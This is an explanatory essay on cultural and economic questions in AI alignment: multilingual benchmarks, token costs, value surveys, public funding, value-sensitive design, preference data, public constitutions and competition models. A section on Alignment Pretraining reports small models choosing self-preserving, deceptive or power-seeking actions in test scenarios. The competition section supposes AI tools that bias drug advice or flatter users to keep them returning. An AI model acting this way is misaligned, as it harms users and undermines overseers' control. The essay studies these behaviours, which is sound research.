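Most multilingual tests consist of translated questions. They measure whether a model can do the same task in another language, but not whether it can answer questions about the people who speak that language.

Han and colleagues hired professional translators to put five sets of tasks into 12 Southeast Asian languages. The table shows the percentage of school mathematics problems that models solved.

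| Model | English | Thai, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Filipino | Eight languages with less available text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 99.2 | 96.5 | 96.4 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 95.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 96.4 | 93.3 | 92.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 96.0 | 91.7 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.2 | 78.3 | 36.2 |

The large commercial models lose little, while the small Qwen model, which is also much older, loses more than half its score. The researchers worked at Google, whose Gemini model ranked first, but models from Anthropic and OpenAI show the same pattern. Some models answered Ilocano arithmetic problems as if they were about health, because "lawas" means "week" in Ilocano but "body" in Cebuano. Cebuano, the larger language, interfered with Ilocano, much as a larger white population may have reduced what radio offered black listeners.

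Translation separates the models more clearly. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tests models by having them translate text through a series of languages and back. Gemini-3-Flash scored 93.0 on well-documented languages and 79.4 on poorly documented ones, where the next-best model scored 64.4. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) finds that every model it tested did better in English than on average across 14 African languages. Translation into African languages was especially difficult, and Wolof was among the weakest languages. But these were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, and their results in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic came close to English on the easier task of identifying a text's topic.

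Speakers of some languages also cost more to serve. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually charge by the token. *The African Language Tax* (2026) counts how many tokens different systems need for the same content. One of OpenAI's tokenizers needs 1.9 times as many for Yoruba as for English, and 7.4 times as many for Amharic, which has its own script. Google's Gemma 4 tokenizer needs only 2.5 times as many for Amharic. Han and colleagues found a similar difference between systems for Lao, which takes nearly 7 times as many tokens as English with GPT-5 and 2.3 times as many with Gemini-3-Pro.

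In the fixed-cost formula, extra tokens reduce m. If an English-speaking user pays $5 and costs $1 to serve, the developer would lose $2.40 on an Amharic speaker who pays the same but needs 7.4 times as many tokens. At 2.5 times as many, the developer would make $2.50. Developers choose a tokenizer before pre-training and can't easily replace it afterwards.

### What surveys of a model's values measure

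Another approach is to give models the questions that social scientists ask people around the world and compare their answers with those from each country. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten such questions to 12 models, on subjects such as God, abortion and national pride. They placed the answers on a well-known map of 88 countries, with one axis running from concern with survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular values. Ten models answered enough questions to appear on the map. All ten, including four Chinese models, landed in the self-expressive half, where English-speaking and Protestant European countries cluster.

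The exact positions are much less reliable. Changing only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far apart as some countries are. Nguyen and Ahmad also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

(variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models

In 49 of 117 cases (42%), the ratio was above 1, meaning that noise was larger than the differences between models. This doesn't undermine the finding that models lean Western. Suppose three models average 7.8, 8.0 and 8.2 on a ten-point scale, each give or take half a point, in a country where people average 3. The noise is too large to rank the models, but all three are far from the country's average. The test is therefore better at showing a shared lean than at identifying which product suits which culture. Most of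 the 12 models were also small or old.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models' answers to 101 World Values Survey questions with those of people in 13 countries. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is as far apart as possible, the models started at about 0.31 to 0.37. The table shows how much closer they came when the researchers changed the prompt.

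| Model | Asked in the local language | Told the user's country | Asked to predict a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.034 |

Asking in Arabic or Hindi barely helped, and three of the four models gave answers slightly further from local values. Models did better when asked to predict what someone in the country would say, so their ordinary answers don't reflect all the information they contain about local values. The improvement was largest for religion and gender roles and smallest for trust in institutions and democracy.

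Part of the starting distance is unavoidable because a model gives one answer, while people in a country disagree. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, even the more popular answer is 0.4 away from the population. It's also unclear that a smaller distance is better. A woman in Jordan who asks for advice about work may not want the average Jordanian's opinion of working women. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on how closely a model should match a population.

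Surveys also miss what answers and actions mean to the people involved. Schmer-Galunder (2026) cites the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's account of cockfights in Bali in *Culture in the Code*. Men there bet large parts of their income at even odds on birds that were visibly outmatched. They did so to express loyalty and save face, so a model that treated the bets as bad gambling would misread them, even if it matched every average in the World Values Survey.

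### Whether AI makes writing and ideas more alike

A model that handled every language perfectly could still narrow what people write. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several experiments. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote argumentative essays with a model produced a less varied set of essays. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more alike. Anderson and colleagues found that people who brainstormed with a model felt more productive while their ideas converged.

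This is another externality, because each writer gets a better story while readers lose variety. No single writer has a reason to give up the help. The convergence may also be towards Western styles. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI help moved prose in that direction.

Similar wording doesn't always mean similar thinking. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) found that code submitted to contests on the website Kaggle became more alike in its literal text, but found no evidence that contestants' approaches had converged. However, because contests reward whatever scores best, entrants have much more reason to look for an approach others have missed than someone writing a condolence letter or a school essay does.

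Researchers often measure how similar texts are by turning each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculating the cosine similarity between the lists. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) finds that this score mainly reflects text length. If AI help changes the length of people's texts, the score could change even if their ideas don't.

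Schmer-Galunder compares the danger to scientific forestry in eighteenth-century Germany, where foresters planted timber trees at regular intervals and cleared the undergrowth. Production rose at first, but the soil deteriorated and the trees became more vulnerable to storms and disease. This damage took generations to become visible. The comparison does not show that culture works the same way, but it does point to a weakness in the experiments, since an hour-long study could not detect damage that takes decades.

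### Whether scale solves the problem

Large developers want customers everywhere, and a model trained on much of the internet learns many languages without a separate project for each, which lowers F in the formula. If adding a language cost $2 million instead of $10 million, a developer earning $3 per person could serve any group of more than about 670,000 speakers.

*Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well abilities carry over between languages in 20 models. Its score is roughly the share of a model's success in one language that carries over to another. With a score of 0.75, a model that solves a problem 8 times out of 10 in English would solve it about 6 times out of 10 in the other language. The median score rose from 0.75 in older models to 0.93 in newer ones on a test of reasoning and general concepts in 29 languages, and from 0.90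 to 0.97 on school mathematics. Some newer models may have seen the questions during training, but the improvement is consistent with the small gaps in Southeast Asia.

A third test took facts from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language and asked models for them in other languages, without web access. Bajpai and colleagues found no similar progress on this test. Knowledge also carried over less well between languages with different scripts, averaging 0.62, compared with 0.79 between languages that share a script. The researchers consider the result less important in practice because models can now search the web. Searching helps with names and dates, but it helps less when it returns instructions for the wrong dryer, and it can't find stories that nobody has put online.

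Longer tasks also reveal gaps that don't show up on school problems. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as agents that search, send emails and manage calendars on a simulated phone, with three attempts at each task. Their success rates were 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower in ten other languages than in English. The Meta researchers attributed 55% of the gap to the agents, 35% to faulty translation and 10% to the automatic grader. If those shares held for the smallest gap, about 5 of the 8.8 points would be due to the agent.

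Caciolai and colleagues tested the effect of model size in one model family, and the gap did not close in larger models. The ten languages included Mandarin and Japanese, whose speakers are a sizeable market, so fixed costs are a poor explanation for this gap. It probably reflects where developers began and what they test, and it may shrink without public help, as the gap in mathematics did.

Scale has weakened the case for subsidising basic ability in languages with a fair amount of written text, but not the case for subsidising local knowledge. Someone still has to record what was never written down, and cheaper computing doesn't lower that cost.

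### Who pays instead

In the opening example, a grant of $4 million would persuade the developer to build the assistant, for a net gain to society of $6 million. A government could instead pay the full $10 million and give the assistant away, so that people who couldn't afford a commercial price could use it too. Singapore and Switzerland have paid for their own models.

In December 2023, Singapore announced S$70 million for a national language-model programme that builds on SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asia. The 27-billion-parameter version of SEA-LION v4 is an adaptation of Gemma 3, which Google lets anyone download, so the results of Han and colleagues allow a comparison of the model before and after it was adapted. The table covers the eight languages with less text available.

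| Task | Gemma-3-27B | SEA-LION-v4-27B | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83.6 | 83.8 | 96.4 |
| Science | 71.5 | 71.5 | 86.1 |
| Answering questions about a text | 73.9 | 74.4 | 81.7 |
| Summarising | 29.7 | 28.8 | 36.2 |
| Translation errors (lower is better) | 6.1 | 6.0 | 3.5 |

The adaptation made almost no difference on these tasks, and Google's commercial model easily beat both versions. Han and colleagues' results give little support to their description of regional training as "a vital strategy". The tests may have missed the benefits, since they consist mainly of translated material and don't cover local customs or natural conversation. Other developers can also build on SEA-LION, as the Indonesian company GoTo did for its Sahabat-AI models, so counting only its direct users would understate its reach.

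Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it from scratch on text in more than 1,000 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English, and published the training data and methods. Given its size and age, Apertus is almost certainly well behind the best commercial systems of late 2026. Its advantages are that outsiders can check what went into it and that its developers paid attention to languages such as Romansh.

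Romansh has roughly 60,000 speakers. If a good assistant were worth $8 to each of them, it would be worth $480,000 in total, so a project costing millions would fail the welfare test. But Romansh is one of Switzerland's national languages, and Swiss voters may think the state owes Romansh speakers the same services as everyone else.

Philanthropic money is more flexible. Ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, launched Humanity AI in October 2025 with a commitment of $500 million over five years. It makes grants instead of building a model, and it works in five areas: democracy, education, work, security, and the humanities and culture. An equal split would give the humanities and culture $20 million a year, enough for two projects the size of the one in the opening example.

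Public and charitable money may achieve more if spent on recordings, translations and tests than on separate models. Han and colleagues paid translators $0.16 a word for the mathematics problems, and at that rate 10 million words would cost $1.6 million. Such material is easy to copy, which discourages private developers from paying for it but helps a funder who wants to improve every model. However, developers could ignore the material or later stop supporting the language, whereas a country with its own model could continue to support it.

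A public funder also has to find out what an improvement is worth to the average person when prices don't reveal it, a problem Spence identified for regulators. Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered an experiment that could help. They planned to show about 5,000 American adults invented AI assistants that differ in price, performance, access and provider. Each person would make ten choices and could always choose none. Half would see only private assistants, and the other half would also see a public one.

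The comparison matters because a popular public assistant might mostly attract people who already use a private one. If 20% chose the public assistant and the private share fell by 15 percentage points, only 5% of people would be new users. Lee and Yang also plan to estimate how much people would pay for each feature. The survey was due to run from January to April 2026, and the registry entry, last updated four days before the start, contains no results. Respondents make hypothetical choices, and the sample is limited to people in the United States who have used AI assistants or are interested in them, so even a strong result would be weak evidence of demand for assistants in Ilocano or Wolof.

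## How public and cultural values can be built in during design and training

Funding recordings, translations and tests helps only if developers use the results. Advocates usually want developers to use them at design time, because changes become more expensive after release. But nobody knows at that stage how a new system will affect people.

### Acting before the effects are known

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to decide what to change. Once the effects are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

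The strongest objection to insisting on building values in at design time is that designers may not foresee the harms. *Doing AI Differently* recalls that early social media platforms launched with few safeguards and simple measures of engagement, and urges AI developers not to repeat the mistake. But it also describes the resulting harms as "unanticipated". If nobody anticipated them, a more conscientious designer might not have known what to prevent.

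Suppose a developer can prevent a possible fault for $1 million before release, and the fault has a one-in-five chance of mattering. If a later repair would cost $20 million, waiting costs $4 million on average, so the developer should act early. If a later repair would cost $2 million, waiting costs only $400,000 on average, so the developer should wait. In general, the developer should act early if c < p × C, where c is the cost of acting early, p is the chance that the fault matters, and C is the cost of a later repair.

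That calculation leaves out harm to other people. If the fault would also do $6 million of harm to outsiders before anyone repaired it, waiting would cost society $1.6 million on average, even with the cheap repair. Acting early would be worth the price to society but not to the developer.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he advised making mistakes cheap to correct, since nobody can foresee them all. He favoured choices with low fixed costs and wanted societies to keep several technical options open. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, high capital needs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle.

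Pre-training a leading AI model has all four of those features. Collingridge also thought competition makes a technology harder to redirect, because rivals focus on improving the same design and stop exploring others. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) adds that generative AI is changing so fast that systems may become entrenched before anyone has examined them properly.

### Which choices a developer can still change

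AI differs from a nuclear power station in that a developer can alter some parts of a released system overnight.

| Choice | How a developer can change it later | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Repeat pre-training, or add text in a later stage | Cost, and the difficulty of removing what the model has learned |
| Objective, such as engagement | Retrain the system with different rewards | Revenue and users' habits may depend on the old objective |
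| Evaluation targets | Adopt different tests | Teams, customers and rivals compare models by the old ones |
| Post-training examples and ratings | Train the model further | Later training may undo the change |
| Instructions and product settings | Edit text or software | Users may object |

Evaluation targets are technically easy to change but can be hard to change in practice. A test with one right answer per question cannot measure whether one reading of a poem is better than another. A developer that uses such a test to choose between versions of a model may keep discarding the version that reads poetry well.

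The evidence on training data is more encouraging for latecomers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained several small models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, about 1% of the training text was added documents in which AI systems faced temptations, such as a chance to avoid being shut down, and behaved well. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with one good and one bad course of action.

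Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. The gap narrowed but persisted after both models went through identical post-training and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model then chose the bad action 34% of the time, while the other model's rate stayed at 9%.

But the text did not have to come early in training. In a separate comparison, also after post-training, a model that had seen such documents throughout its training chose badly 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that had seen them only in an extra billion tokens at the end. A full training run took about 20,000 hours on a single high-end chip, and training on a billion tokens takes a tiny fraction of that time. However, the models that received the documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points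 lower on average in tests of general ability.

These experiments measured whether models would deceive people or seek power, not whether they understood a culture. The models were also small and trained only in English. A model may need far less text to learn to turn down power than to learn a literary tradition.

Values added late may also be easier to lose. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites research by Ji and colleagues in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pre-training was far more robust. A developer that teaches a released model to handle mourning customs properly would need to check that the next update has not removed that behaviour.

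The start of post-training seems to be the decisive stage for the opinions a model expresses. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama and Qwen models at many points during post-training with 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. When one small Llama model learned from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an AI system, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. When the same model learned instead from Alpaca, a set of machine-written exercises, its share of answers in favour of immigration rose by 15 points.

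Preference training usually had less effect, because the preferred and rejected answers tended to express the same values. But one method raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points.

Bhatia and colleagues think training on WildChat made models more neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. A developer that chooses a dataset for its conversational style may therefore train its model on another company's view of what a chatbot should say. The developer can correct that choice without repeating pre-training.

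The case for building values in early is therefore strongest for deep fluency and for objectives that a business has come to depend on, and weak for tone, rules and expressed opinions. Developers also get another chance to build values in when they train a new model from scratch, so the opportunity may not be lost for good when it closes in the way advocates describe.

### Starting with the people a system affects

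Value sensitive design is an established method for working out which values a technology should serve. Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington developed it, and *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) adapts it to AI. The method combines three kinds of investigation, which designers can repeat as they learn more.

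Designers of the museum guide that had to tell a disputed founding story use the conceptual investigation to list everyone the guide affects, what those people may value and where the values conflict. The list includes indirect stakeholders, such as descendants of the people in the story who will never visit the museum. In the empirical investigation, the designers ask the people on the list what matters to them. In the technical investigation, the designers examine how the existing software helps or hinders those values and what they could build instead.

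Umbrello and van de Poel turn values into norms and norms into design requirements. For the museum, the value might be respect for the community that keeps the oral history. The norm could be that the guide should not present a disputed event as settled. The requirement could then be that each answer names the source of each version.

The method addresses the externality directly because it includes people who neither buy nor sell the product. But the developer only learns what these people want, and may still decide that acting on it would cost too much.

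Machine learning adds another difficulty. Umbrello and van de Poel imagine a tax office that builds a system to select returns for extra scrutiny. Even if the designers remove ethnicity and everything that could stand in for it, the system may learn a biased rule that is hard to detect. The two researchers therefore want designers to release systems gradually, monitor them throughout their use and redesign them when necessary, which is close to Collingridge's advice.

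Their main case, a Covid contact-tracing app, illustrates the method but doesn't test it, so it doesn't show how much the method improves a product. The cost is mostly staff time. Interviewing 40 people at $500 each would cost a museum $20,000, but a general-purpose assistant has thousands of uses, each with its own stakeholders. The method therefore suits an operator with a specific task better than the developer of the underlying model. *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026), for example, considers how AI might help and hinder a single activity.

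### Choosing and documenting the training text

Developers collect documents for pre-training, then filter out some and give others extra weight. Tice and colleagues compared filtering with weighting. Filtering out most discussion of AI, which replaced about 9% of the pre-training text, reduced the model's bad choices from 45% to 31%. Adding good examples amounting to 1% of the text reduced them to 9%. If the same held for culture, a developer would do better to add good accounts of a community than to try to remove every bad one. It may not hold, because the added documents closely matched the test scenarios. But the effect was just as large on a second set of questions for which the researchers had written no documents.

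Documentation means recording where a text came from, who made it and why, whether they agreed to its use, and what the collection leaves out. It helps other people spot a gap or a misuse, and it saves the developer from reconstructing the history of its data when somebody complains, though it doesn't change the model by itself. Documenting billions of web pages takes far more work than documenting one archive, so a developer might reasonably start with the sources it weights most heavily.

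### Raters and the answers they compare

Developers can also recruit a wider range of people to compare answers in preference training. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares three public preference datasets. HH is an early dataset from Anthropic, and PRISM is the 75-country collection that Kirk and colleagues later used for training. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, built the third, Community Alignment.

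| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Typical comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |

The team found that diverse raters are not enough if the answers they compare are all alike. Suppose a grieving user writes to a chatbot, and some raters would prefer a reply that draws on religious faith. If every reply is secular, the raters can't express that preference, because faith adds nothing to the difference in reward that the preference-training formula uses. If one reply is religious and a rater values that at 2 points, the formula predicts that the rater will choose it 88% of the time, other things being equal, and the model can learn the preference from those choices.

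Ordinary sampling rarely produces a traditional answer, such as a religious one. Zhang and colleagues found that, on average across the models they tested, four independent attempts included a traditional answer only 15% of the time, as would happen if a model gave one 4% of the time. When they instead asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

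The team then tested whether models could learn from the more varied answers by trying four ways of steering two Llama models towards traditional, secular, survival or self-expression values. Models fine-tuned on ordinary answers expressed the chosen value better than the original model only about half the time, little better than chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With varied answers from a single model, they did so 70% to 90% of the time.

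This is good evidence that variety makes values easier to learn, but it does not show that users were better off. An AI judge both chose the preferred answers and graded the results. It agreed with human labels 86% of the time on one pair of values and 78% on the other. Zhang and colleagues don't recommend releasing a model trained towards any one of the four values.

For Community Alignment, human raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among four answers at a time and explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree as well as what the average person likes.

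The company that supplied the raters paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. If each comparison took three minutes, their pay totaled about $330,000 to $1 million, which is small next to the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading model. Meta also published the dataset for anyone to use, so companies sometimes pay for such work even when rivals can copy it.

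### Rules drafted with the public

In Constitutional AI, a developer writes a list of principles, a model uses them to judge which of two answers is better, and the developer trains the model towards the better answers. Companies usually write the principles themselves. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public to write them instead.

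The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region, and left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that training could not meet, which left 275 statements.

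Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike, and in this case it found two. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other group that agreed. The table applies this to three invented statements, with 70% of people in group A and 30% in group B.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Overall agreement | Score |
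|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular with one group | 90% | 40% | 75% | 0.36 |
| Fairly popular with both | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |
| Very popular with both | 90% | 85% | 88.5% | 0.77 |

The researchers chose a cut-off of 0.723 to get 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. Only the last statement in the table would pass. A statement with equal support in both groups needs about 85% agreement to pass, which is close to the near-universal agreement that Korinek and Balwit have in mind.

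*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a large group that votes as a bloc, but not a small community scattered across both groups. Suppose a religious minority makes up 2% of each group and unanimously rejects a principle that 90% of each group's other members support. The minority's opposition lowers the score only from 0.81 to 0.78, so the principle still passes.

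Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard test of social bias, with an especially large improvement for disability. One model was slightly more harmless, equivalent to winning about 53% of the time, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which one.

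The public's model also matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model declined to give opinions more often. People had asked for an impartial assistant, which does not answer surveys the way they do. A developer that trained its model to match opinion polls might therefore give the public something it had not asked for.

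The researchers did not directly measure whether the model followed its principles. A year later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that no one had yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle. The benefit of lower bias was measured, but only with one pair of models and in one country.

Public input of this kind is cheap. Recruitment would cost about $20,000 at $20 a participant. Staff time spent moderating and rewriting statements, and the extra training and testing, would probably cost more.

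### What the humanities would add

The methods so far mostly collect opinions. Scholars in the humanities study what texts, images and customs mean, which people often cannot explain in a survey.

*Doing AI Differently*, a white paper led by Drew Hemment and Cody Kommers at the Alan Turing Institute, argues that AI systems now produce culture without any framework for interpreting it. It proposes "interpretive AI", which would treat ambiguity and context as part of the task and offer several valid readings where a current system might give one. It also recommends a wider range of AI designs, and systems in which people and AI work together instead of one replacing the other.

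Research councils in Britain and Canada have committed £1 million to international projects that will test these ideas. The white paper calls the work "high-risk" because much of interpretation is hard to formalise, and sets 2030 as the date for visible results. The approach is still a proposal, though the paper's summary claims that the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed its "measurable value" by including humanities scholars in its technical teams. The summary gives no measurement, and DeepSeek's success could have many other causes.

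Some researchers describe related work as computational hermeneutics, after the theory of interpretation. In this view, a text's meaning depends on who reads it and in what setting, so a single answer key is a poor test of understanding. To test the museum guide, evaluators might ask members of both communities to read its account, say what it gets wrong and then read the revision. This too is mainly a proposal, and it would cost more than an automatic test because people have to keep taking part.

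*Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (Klein, Martin and colleagues, 2026) makes eight claims, each with a suggested next step. It argues, for instance, that no dataset can be truly representative, so developers should acknowledge the perspectives their data contains. It also recommends asking whether a smaller model would do the job better, and whether the people whose knowledge a dataset records have authorised its use.

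One example could change how developers filter training data. In 1912 the Jamaican-American poet Claude McKay published *Constab Ballads* in his own version of a historical Jamaican dialect, full of dropped letters and accent marks. Software that discards text unlike standard English, in order to remove spam and scanning errors, might throw out the poems or "correct" their spelling.

A literary scholar would tell the developer to keep the spelling and label the poems with their date, place and form. The scholar would also warn against using them as a sample of how Jamaicans speak now, since McKay wrote them as verse more than a century ago. To test whether the labelled poems help, the developer could train two small models, one with them and one without, and ask specialists to compare the models' explanations of a poem that was in neither model's training data.

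Klein and colleagues want humanities research to influence how developers build AI, but they also warn computer scientists against simply extracting it. *Doing AI Differently* accepts that some cultural meaning may need protection from computation. This complicates the market-failure argument, in which missing knowledge is something developers supply too little of. A community may have good reasons to keep a ceremony or a story out of a model, and it would be a mistake to count its absence as a loss.

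### When a value becomes a number

Developers can train and test a model only on what they can record, and recording a value loses some of its meaning. For example, the museum guide could name the source of every version and still sound condescending about one of them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

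This is a good reason not to rely on a single score, but measuring is still useful because even a crude test can catch a model that depends on stereotypes about disabled people. Developers can also keep more of what people mean by collecting their reasons as well as their choices, as Zhang and colleagues did, or by asking them to judge particular cases. Companies tend to prefer scores because somebody has to read the written answers.

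### Participation without power

A company can consult the public without changing anything important. Genus and Stirling note that critics of public engagement in science make this complaint, because the main commitments are often made elsewhere and earlier. The Americans who helped write a chatbot's constitution could influence how it answered questions, but they had no say in whether Anthropic should build it, who should profit from it or what data it should learn from. Huang and colleagues warn that their method could do harm by distracting from public input into such decisions.

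Still, the exercise had some effect, since about half the public's ideas were new and the resulting model behaved differently. One way to judge participation is by whether it can make a company do something it would rather not do. Collingridge set a high standard, under which the groups a technology affects would share power and each have a veto. Those vetoes could block useful products as well as harmful ones, so a more practical version might cover only particular uses, such as uses of a community's sacred texts.

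### Whose values the experts bring

Someone has to choose the stakeholders, the seed statements and the texts. Friedman and colleagues proposed a list of thirteen values for designers to consider, including privacy, trust and courtesy. Critics would rather let stakeholders name their own values. Umbrello and van de Poel see weaknesses in both approaches, because a list can miss what matters in a particular place, while stakeholders may fail to express an important value or may not be consulted. *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (2023) warns that some methods for designing chatbots around values are open to researchers' subjectivity and lack empirical rigour.

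A few dominant experts can do damage. Genus and Stirling recall that in the 1930s the findings of one leading authority on lead, Kehoe, became the basis for a mistaken limit for safe exposure. But leaving experts out would not make AI neutral, because the choices would then fall to engineers by default. Collingridge's answer was to expect experts to disagree and let them argue openly for different positions. For a training dataset, that could mean publishing the selection rules and paying a second group of scholars, chosen by the community concerned, to criticise those rules.

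### Cultures that disagree and change

A developer could misuse cultural knowledge by giving each country a fixed profile. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that substantial shares of people in every country preferred traditional answers and substantial shares preferred secular ones. A model that gave every Indian user a traditional answer and every French user a secular one would therefore fail many people in both countries.

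Profiles also go out of date, and a model that keeps repeating one could make it harder for people to depart from it.

The evidence supports teaching models a wide range of values without assigning those values to users by nationality. For the grieving user, the assistant could follow any cues about faith in the message, or ask. The model would need to write both kinds of reply well, and a developer that trains only on the average preference may never produce such a model.

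## What economic models say competition does to alignment

If customers leave AI companies that serve them badly for rivals, customers and regulators will shape the values of AI systems more than their developers' personal views will. One exception would be a market so concentrated that no rival can take customers from the leading developer. This could happen because large developers can train and run models more cheaply than small ones.

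Even a competitive market could shape AI systems badly. Several recent models of competition give opposite results because they rest on different assumptions about what companies compete for and what their customers know.

### How opposite biases can cancel out

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) makes the best theoretical case for markets. It considers a user who consults AI models from several developers before making a decision. No developer has to share her goals, as long as some weighted average of the developers' goals comes close to hers.

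Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be its value to developer i. The condition is that for every action and every state,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The weights w add up to 1 and none is negative, c is a constant, and ε is the largest error that remains.

The main example is a doctor whose AI tools come from drug companies. Suppose half of all patients need drug X and the other half need drug Y. Each company wants patients to be treated well, but it also gains 3 points when the doctor prescribes its own drug and loses 3 when she prescribes its rival's.

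| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Quality of treatment | Value to maker of X | Value to maker of Y | Average of the two makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| X | Y | 4 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Y | X | 4 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Y | Y | 6 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

One company values quality plus a bias, and the other values quality minus the same bias. Their average is exactly quality, so the condition holds with ε = 0.

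If only the maker of X offered a model, that model could recommend X for everyone. The doctor cannot tell the patients apart, so she would have no reason to prescribe anything else. Treatment quality would average 5, and the maker of X would get 8. The maker of Y would get only 2, but could raise that to 6 by releasing a model that gives honest advice. The doctor would then prescribe the right drug every time.

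The general proof works in the same way. In an equilibrium, no developer can gain by changing its model while the others keep theirs, even if it switches to the model that is best for the user. Each developer's payoff is therefore at least as high as it would be if she had that model, and so is the weighted average of their payoffs. Because that average matches the user's own payoff to within ε, she ends up at most 2ε worse off than with a perfectly aligned model. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, she loses at most 0.1.

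This guarantee requires a lot of the user, who must know how each model behaves, draw the right conclusions from its output and act on them. Collina and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for a user who makes some mistakes, and a version in which she tests all the models and then uses only the best. They describe their analysis as highly stylised, partly because it assumes that developers reach an equilibrium that would be very hard to compute.

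The developers in the economic model also care only about what the user does, not about whether she uses their product. The maker of Y is just as happy if the doctor learns about Y from a rival's AI. That may fit a drug company, but it poorly describes a developer that earns its money from subscriptions or advertising.

### Biases that developers share

Competition does not remove a bias that every developer has. Suppose some patients would do best with physiotherapy, which has a quality of 6 for them, against 5 for either drug, X or Y. Suppose also that both companies gain an extra 2 points whenever the doctor prescribes any drug. If she divides these patients evenly between X and Y, each company gets 7 on average. If she learns about physiotherapy and prescribes it instead, each gets 6, so neither has a reason to tell her.

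Flattery could cause the same problem as the advice that leaves out physiotherapy. If every developer earns more when users keep coming back, and flattery brings them back, no weighting of the developers will cancel their shared incentive to flatter. The theorem still applies, but ε is larger, so the guarantee is weaker.

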